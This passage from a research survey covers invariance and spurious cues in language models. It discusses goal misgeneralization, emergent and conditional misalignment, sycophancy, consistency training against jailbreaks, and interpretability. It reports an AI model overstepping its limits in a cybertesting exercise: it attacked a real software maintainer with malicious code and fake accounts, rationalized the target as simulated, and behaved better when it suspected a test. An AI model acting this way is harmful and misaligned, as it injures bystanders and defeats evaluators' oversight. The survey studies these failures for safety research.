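| Qwen3-8B | None | 20.8% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Up to 4,096 tokens | 31.7% | 25.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 31.7% | 29.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | Up to 4,096 tokens | 49.2% | 43.3% | 32.9% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in every column, but it also made the irrelevant text more harmful. For the larger model, the nested scenario reduced accuracy by 9% of its original level without reasoning and by 33% with reasoning. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning text, which draws the model's attention away from the original question as it grows.

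This experiment measured correct answers to mathematics problems, so although they describe the effect as a collapse of alignment, it does not show that longer reasoning weakens a model's tendency to respect people's wishes. The effect was also smaller in other models. Claude Haiku 4.5's loss from nonsense text grew from 1.7 to 3.3 points, and 3.3 points is one of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of logic questions, GLM-4.6 lost 0.1 points without reasoning and 0.3 with it.

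### An agent that learned to go right

A model can also stay competent in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental examples, using small neural networks that learned to play video games from rewards. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin.

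A success rate alone can hide this failure. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in about 55.5%, because the coin often lay in its path.

The agent consistently went right, wherever the coin was. But going right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between them. Invariant risk minimization has the same difficulty with coloured digits if colour predicts the label equally well in all the training environments.

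Moving the coin during training removed the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, and that doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere, even though it had never seen one in the other four fifths during training.

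The amount of variation needed depends on the task. In a maze game where the reward, a piece of cheese, was always in the upper right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the preference must have come from this kind of network learning colour more readily.

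### Training that selects among conditional policies

Varied training conditions help only if training can find a rule that works in all of them. Barzdukas and colleagues built language models for which training could not find such a rule. The models were mixtures of conditional policies, meaning several characters that each behave well on some kinds of question and badly on others. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, accuracy fell to zero on the unrewarded questions but ended close to the original model's 65% on the rewarded ones. The model therefore kept its ability to answer, and training changed only when it used that ability.

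A larger version had twenty characters and six kinds of question, which all drew on the same set of questions and differed only in a label. Each character answered three kinds and refused the rest. Rewarding correct answers on three kinds raised accuracy on those three to about 60%, while accuracy on the other three fell to zero.

Another version simulated a developer who regularly retrains a model on recent requests. The labels were now years, and each character refused questions dated after its own cutoff. Training on questions from 2025 improved accuracy for that year, and further training on questions from 2026 improved accuracy for 2026, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero throughout. None of the characters answered questions from 2027, so selecting among them could not produce a model that did. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, could still learn to seek the coin, and a few randomly placed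 coins were enough to make that the better rule.

These models behave differently depending on cues, and tests on the rewarded questions alone would not reveal this. The same pattern appeared in three other language models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. But the researchers had difficulty removing several of the artificial features at once, such as the explicit labels and the characters' names, so the larger versions don't show how common such failures are in ordinary training either.

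### Misbehavior near its training data

A language model's behavior can also come to depend on cues when nobody has deliberately trained it to play separate characters. Fine-tuning (further training) on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model that has learned to write insecure programs may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

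In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined three proposed remedies: mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and adding instructions that present the bad behavior as acceptable. All three reduced or eliminated misbehavior on the standard test questions, but it returned when the questions resembled the bad training data.

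In one experiment, a fifth of the training examples were insecure programs and the rest were harmless conversations. The resulting version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when its instructions asked for answers laid out like code, which is more than 50 times as often. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from below 2.1% to 31.2%, more than 14 times as high. The earlier example of a bound on the failure rate assumed that a model fails at most ten times as often on untested inputs as on tested ones, which would have been wrong for both models.

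Training on 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure programs did not remove the problem either. The cue can also be an ordinary topic. In another experiment, the only harmful training examples were recipes for fish dishes. The model then gave no misaligned answers to a message about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were misaligned when the message mentioned a fishing trip.

If misbehavior appears mainly near the data that caused it, people might be able to predict where it will spread. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this with the base model, meaning the model before the harmful fine-tuning:

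1. Run the base model on the harmful training data and record its activations, the numbers that a network computes internally, in one of the middle layers. Take their average.
2. Run the base model on a new prompt and measure how far its activations lie from this average. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two.
3. Fine-tune the model on the harmful data, and have another language model score how harmful its answer to the new prompt is, from 0 to 100.

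The researchers tested 12 combinations of model and training data on 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Answers were less harmful at greater distances, with an average rank correlation of −0.73, where −1 means a perfect decreasing relation. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so the prompts alone do not explain the relation.

This figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest, although the relation appeared in many layers. A rank correlation shows which prompts are riskier, but not how often the model will fail on them.

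Distance poorly predicted the effect of small changes in wording. The researchers appended a few random tokens to each of eight questions in 200 different ways. The range of harm scores across versions of the same question averaged 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. The correlation between score and distance was at most 0.12 in magnitude for these changes and 0.23 for paraphrases.

A predictor that uses a direction in the activations instead of a single distance did better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.75. But finding that direction requires harm scores from the fine-tuned model on hundreds of prompts, so the predictor can't forecast the effect of training in advance.

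Transfer is therefore only partly predictable. Someone who knows which training examples are harmful can use a prompt's distance from them to judge which kinds of prompt are riskier, but not which wordings. This sensitivity to wording is also direct evidence against the invariance assumption for these models, since random tokens at the end of a question should not change whether an answer is acceptable. It is unclear how far this applies to models without harmful fine-tuning.

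### Replaying an attack on a real person

In July 2026, a model misbehaved without having been trained to do so for an experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

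Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated, so it might simply have made a mistake about the facts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident:

1. They took a summary of the model's work so far, from the point where it was about to submit the malicious code.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real.
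3. They let the model continue from the edited summary, while a simulator without internet access supplied the responses of websites and tools.
4. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the exercise and whether it would harm a real person.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in only three of 25 runs. It usually needed an explicit prohibition to stop, even though the facts alone should have been enough.

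Whether the target was a real bystander had no effect on the model's attack rate, though it should have. The bad behavior was stable in this respect, but the model's judgment depended on a cue. Given the same information, it condemned the attack when asked about it and carried it out while working on the task. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm. A test made up of questions about values could therefore give a perfect score to a model that acts quite differently.

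Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they did not have the information about its training needed to check this. They also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. For example, the model often inferred that a project's maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

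To see whether the incident was isolated, they also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
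| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

A model can have a low rate of harmful behavior only because the harm was difficult to carry out. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its written reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might try where an attack was easier. This evidence is uncertain, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determined its behavior.

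Opus 5.5 comes closest to stable good behavior, since it didn't attack in the replayed incident either. However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues observed that models that suspect such a test generally do not attack. They could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or only better at recognizing tests. If the models had only become better at recognizing tests, their good behavior depends on a cue that real use would often lack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

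Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might attack less often if it believed its targets were real. But Mythos 5 called its target simulated when the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model calls the situation a simulation.

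## Training and testing language models for invariance

Language models don't reliably ignore irrelevant context, so researchers have tried to train them to ignore it. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) compares environments to find which features are unstable. Most of the methods below instead start with an attribute that someone has already judged irrelevant, and train the model to respond the same way whatever the attribute's value.

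### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give this aim a precise definition. Let Z be an attribute that should not affect a prediction, such as a film's genre when a program infers star ratings from reviews. Let X(z) be the text the reviewer would have written if Z had been z and nothing else had differed. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f gives the same output for every version of the text:

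f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

whichever two values z and z′ one compares. Ordinary data contain only one version of each review, so nobody can check this directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that any such predictor must meet in data where Z is recorded. The right condition depends on the direction of causation.

A film's rating causes the text of the review, because the reviewer writes to explain the rating. Suppose 80% of comedy reviews and 20% of horror reviews are positive, and a predictor that ignores genre correctly labels 90% of positive reviews and 90% of negative reviews in each genre. It then labels 74% of comedy reviews and 26% of horror reviews as positive. A penalty on that difference would count against the predictor even though it works as intended. The correct condition compares reviews with the same rating across genres, and the predictor meets it because its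 accuracy for each rating is the same in both genres.

Suppose the task is to predict whether shoppers will vote a review helpful, and Z is whether the review is favourable. Here the text causes the label. Half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones are detailed. Favourable reviews get a helpful vote 90% of the time if detailed and 50% if brief, compared with 50% and 10% for unfavourable ones, because some products attract both favourable reviews and generous voters. A predictor that uses only detail gives both groups the same distribution of predictions. But among reviews voted helpful, 64% of the favourable ones and 83% of the unfavourable ones are detailed, so the condition that was right for film ratings would penalize the correct predictor here.

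In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in some Amazon reviews so that the alteration was correlated with the rating. They then switched the alteration and counted how often the predicted rating changed. With the right penalty, it changed in 1.4% of reviews. The lowest rate with the wrong penalty was 2.8%, and that model was less accurate. On another dataset, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to the irrelevant attribute than no penalty did.

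These experiments tested the same attribute that training had penalized, so they don't show whether the model also ignores other attributes. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Requiring counterfactual invariance can also exclude useful information. If enthusiastic reviewers write longer reviews, and length makes reviews more helpful, a predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm cannot use length, even though length improves predictions everywhere.

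### Rewards that ignore length and flattery

A reward model that scores long or flattering answers too highly will teach a language model to produce them. Fokoué describes two 2025 proposals for causal reward models, which must give a response the same score whenever the context differs only in irrelevant features. One way to do this is to average the score over those features:

r(y) = sum over z of r(y, z)·P(z)

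Suppose raters give correct answers an average score of 0.8 if they are long and 0.6 if they are short, and wrong answers 0.5 if long and 0.3 if short. If half of all answers are long, averaging over length gives a reward of 0.7 for a correct answer and 0.4 for a wrong one, so padding an answer no longer raises its reward.

But an answer may be longer because it includes a necessary warning, and averaging over length would remove the credit the answer deserves for it. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the same problem and discards too much when the relevant part of a text is correlated with the irrelevant attribute.

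Fokoué also suggests assigning response templates at random to separate the effect of quality on ratings from that of format. Because templates change format without changing quality, this would show how much raters reward format. It could not isolate the effect of quality in the way he proposes, which requires something that changes quality but not format. He argues for these remedies mathematically and does not report how well they work on listed cues or new ones.

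A better reward model may also come too late to prevent sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages of three open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Sycophancy appeared to arise mainly in pretraining and in fine-tuning on example responses, before any training on people's preferences. If so, a reward model has to remove existing sycophancy, which is harder than not introducing it.

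### Training on pairs of prompts

Consistency training works on the language model directly. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, used it on OpenAI's GPT-3.5:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the question, such as a user's remark that the answer might be B.
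3. Fine-tune the model to give its original response to the question with the cue.

The method needs no correct answers because the model generates its own targets. The researchers made 10,000 such pairs, all using a suggested answer as the cue. They picked the suggestions at random so that some were right, because a model trained only on wrong suggestions might learn to reject whatever a user says.

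They then tested the model on new questions with the cue used in training and eight other cues. The first five rows of the table show how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. The last two rows show how often the model changed its answer. The control model had extra training on its own responses to questions without cues.

| Cue | Before | Control | After |
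|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Black square beside one option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Order of two options reversed | 51% | 48% | 49% |

Across the eight new cues, the effect fell by 37% on average, compared with 12% for the control. This is the best evidence here that training on one cue can transfer to others, but the transfer was uneven, with almost none for the order of the options, where the prompt contains no extra text to ignore. When every training pair worded the suggestion the same way, the average reduction on new cues was only 20%.

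Later studies used newer models but tested them mainly on the kind of cue used in training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared this output training with training that matches internal activations. The activation training minimizes the average squared distance between the model's activations with the cue and the original model's activations without it, over the words that end both prompts. On new questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 27B avoided that answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after output training and 80.1% after activation training. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and reached 89.2% after output training and 86.7% after activation training. A model that rejected every suggestion would get a perfect score on this test, so the results don't fully establish that the models had learned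 to ignore suggestions.

Fine-tuning on fixed responses can also damage other abilities. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), the model instead writes a new response at each training step to the prompt with the cue. A frozen copy of the original model then computes the probability of each token in that response, given the prompt without the cue. If the model gave a token a probability of 50% and the copy gives it 5%, training makes that token less likely.

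The researchers trained three models on 14,222 pairs and tested them on 6,000 new questions with the same cue format. The models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after ordinary consistency training and 8.1% after the new method. On three tests of general ability, one model's scores fell by 15 to 35 points after ordinary consistency training and by at most about 7 after the new method.

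### Models that become consistently wrong

Consistency training extends whatever the model does without the cue to prompts that contain the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied this training to open models they had first trained to misbehave. The table shows the average change in the misbehavior rate, in percentage points.

| Fault the model started with | Output training | Activation training |
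|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how tasks are scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on a misleading word in reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The two changes in the third row and the 10-point rise in sycophancy are not statistically significant, but the 18.8-point rise is. Africa and Mani's explanation for the 18.8-point rise is that these models were often sycophantic even without the cue, so training spread the sycophancy to more situations. Irpan and colleagues had avoided this problem in their experiments on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) by keeping only requests that the model refused when asked directly.

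Five other methods, which fine-tune a model on answers it has generated and in some cases selected, also tended to increase sycophancy. So did selecting answers with a separately trained reward model. The increase averaged 19.8 points in Llama 3.1 base models and was close to zero in the versions Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The risk may therefore be small for a model that already behaves well, but a developer has to check that separately, because a consistency score would improve in either case.

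### Context that should change the answer

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for consistency as a general training goal. They add a consistency term to an ordinary training objective instead of using it alone, because a model could be perfectly invariant by giving every user the same reply. They also distinguish invariance from equivariance, where a change in the input should produce a corresponding change in the output. For example, if a medicine's dose is proportional to body weight, doubling the weight in a question should double the dose in the answer.

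Whoever builds the training pairs must decide whether the detail they remove should affect the answer. Removing a user's opinion is reasonable for a question about arithmetic but not for a question about which holiday that user would enjoy. A mistake in either direction makes the model's answers worse. When Irpan and colleagues used output training against jailbreaks, the share of one set of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also answered fewer harmless requests that had been chosen to look harmful, 73.1% instead of 98.1%. After activation training, it answered 95.2% of these harmless requests but still complied with 52.2% of the harmful ones.

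Pairs of prompts can also teach a model to use context that it has neglected. In another experiment by Han and colleagues, the frozen copy's prompt included a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the model's prompt contained only a parent's request for a recipe. Training rewarded the model for answering as if its own prompt had included the fact. On safety topics absent from training, the new method outperformed ordinary fine-tuning in two of three models and matched it in the third.

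In the replayed attack, Mythos 5 carried on whether or not the target was a real person, so it would have needed this second kind of training rather than more invariance.

These methods also cover only cues someone thinks of. Their effects can transfer to other cues, as they did in GPT-3.5, but a developer can measure this transfer only on cues that the testers thought of and the trainers left out.

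### Agreement as a test of truth

Lopez-Paz proposes using invariance to judge whether a statement is true. Language models learn which words are probable, but he argues that probability is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth. Rare events happen every day, so an improbable statement can be true. If the training text repeated often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, a model would learn to say so, even though it is false. A person would believe it only if encyclopedias, newspapers, teachers and friends all agreed.

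He sketches a procedure for applying this idea when a model answers a question:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
2. Have it answer from each perspective, for example as three different medical specialists considering the same symptoms, or in several languages.
3. Ask it what the answers have in common and use that as the final answer. If they share nothing, the model should decline to answer.
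4. Optionally, fine-tune the model on the result.

Existing methods sample several answers to the same prompt and take a majority vote, whereas this one varies the prompt. Lopez-Paz supports it with philosophical arguments and an analogy to IRM, and reports no experiments. He concedes that the evidence for IRM was limited but thinks language models may do better, because their written reasoning can reveal what an answer rests on. For instance, a model might write that a bird must be a waterbird because there is water behind it.

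This works only if the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer, and often it doesn't. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses in which a model had followed a misleading cue. Most kinds of cue were never mentioned in the reasoning.

The more basic problem is errors that all the contexts share. Suppose that on 5% of questions a model repeats a mistake from its training text in every context. On the other 95%, each context independently gives a wrong answer 20% of the time. A single answer is then wrong 24% of the time. If the procedure accepts only answers on which ten contexts agree, it answers about 15% of the questions and gets a third of those wrong. Requiring agreement removes almost all the independent errors, but it also removes most of the correct answers and none of the shared mistakes. A majority vote would do better, with about 8% wrong or tied, but adding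 more contexts could not bring that below 5%.

The Berlin example has the same weakness. If the false claim appeared throughout a model's training data, the model might repeat it when answering as a geographer, as a tourist and in French, and the procedure would then accept it. As Lopez-Paz acknowledges, exposing such errors takes other models, retrieved documents or experiments. The choice of contexts can also make the procedure reject a true claim. A model playing someone who believes the Earth is flat will deny that the Earth is round, so someone has to know that this persona is unreliable and exclude it.

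### Evidence from inside the network

A claim about how a network works might cover more conditions than any comparison of its outputs. For example, if researchers could show that the part of a model that determines whether it refuses a request never uses the user's tone, they would not have to test every tone.

Neural networks are unusually well suited to causal analysis. A network is a set of equations, and researchers can overwrite any internal value and run the remaining equations unchanged. Modularity, which is uncertain for economies and cells, therefore holds exactly for networks. But choosing the variables is difficult because individual activations seldom correspond to concepts like "refusal" or "tone".

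*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims about language models, uses refusal as an example to explain what different kinds of evidence support. If activations in some layer predict refusals, information about refusal can be read from them, but the network may not use it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that they are the only mechanism or that the effect will persist with new jailbreaks.

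Irpan and colleagues gave a small model, Gemma 2 2B, questions that included a user's wrong suggestion, and replaced its activations with those from the same questions without the suggestion. This raised the rate at which the model avoided the wrong answer from 49% to 86%. Replacing the activations in only one layer raised it to 65%, so no single layer they tested accounted for the whole effect.

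They also found that similar behavior can have different internal causes. In Gemma 3 4B, both versions of consistency training reduced sycophancy by about the same amount. Activation training kept the activations with and without the cue close together, as intended, while output training moved them further apart. Two models that look equally consistent in tests could therefore respond differently to a new cue.

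A model's internal features can change meaning between contexts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers had identified from a model's activations on chat conversations, but which failed to generalize when the same model processed ordinary web text. The paper also gives the example of a translation model whose training data contain male doctors but no female doctors or other men. A neuron that responds to these people could represent "doctor" or "male", and only inputs that separate the two can show which. The CoinRun agent's goal was similarly ambiguous until researchers moved the coin.

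Lee and colleagues propose that a claim about a mechanism should have to predict failures on new inputs before anyone observes them. Li and colleagues' measure of distance from harmful training data partly meets this standard, since it predicted which kinds of prompt were risky but not which wordings were.
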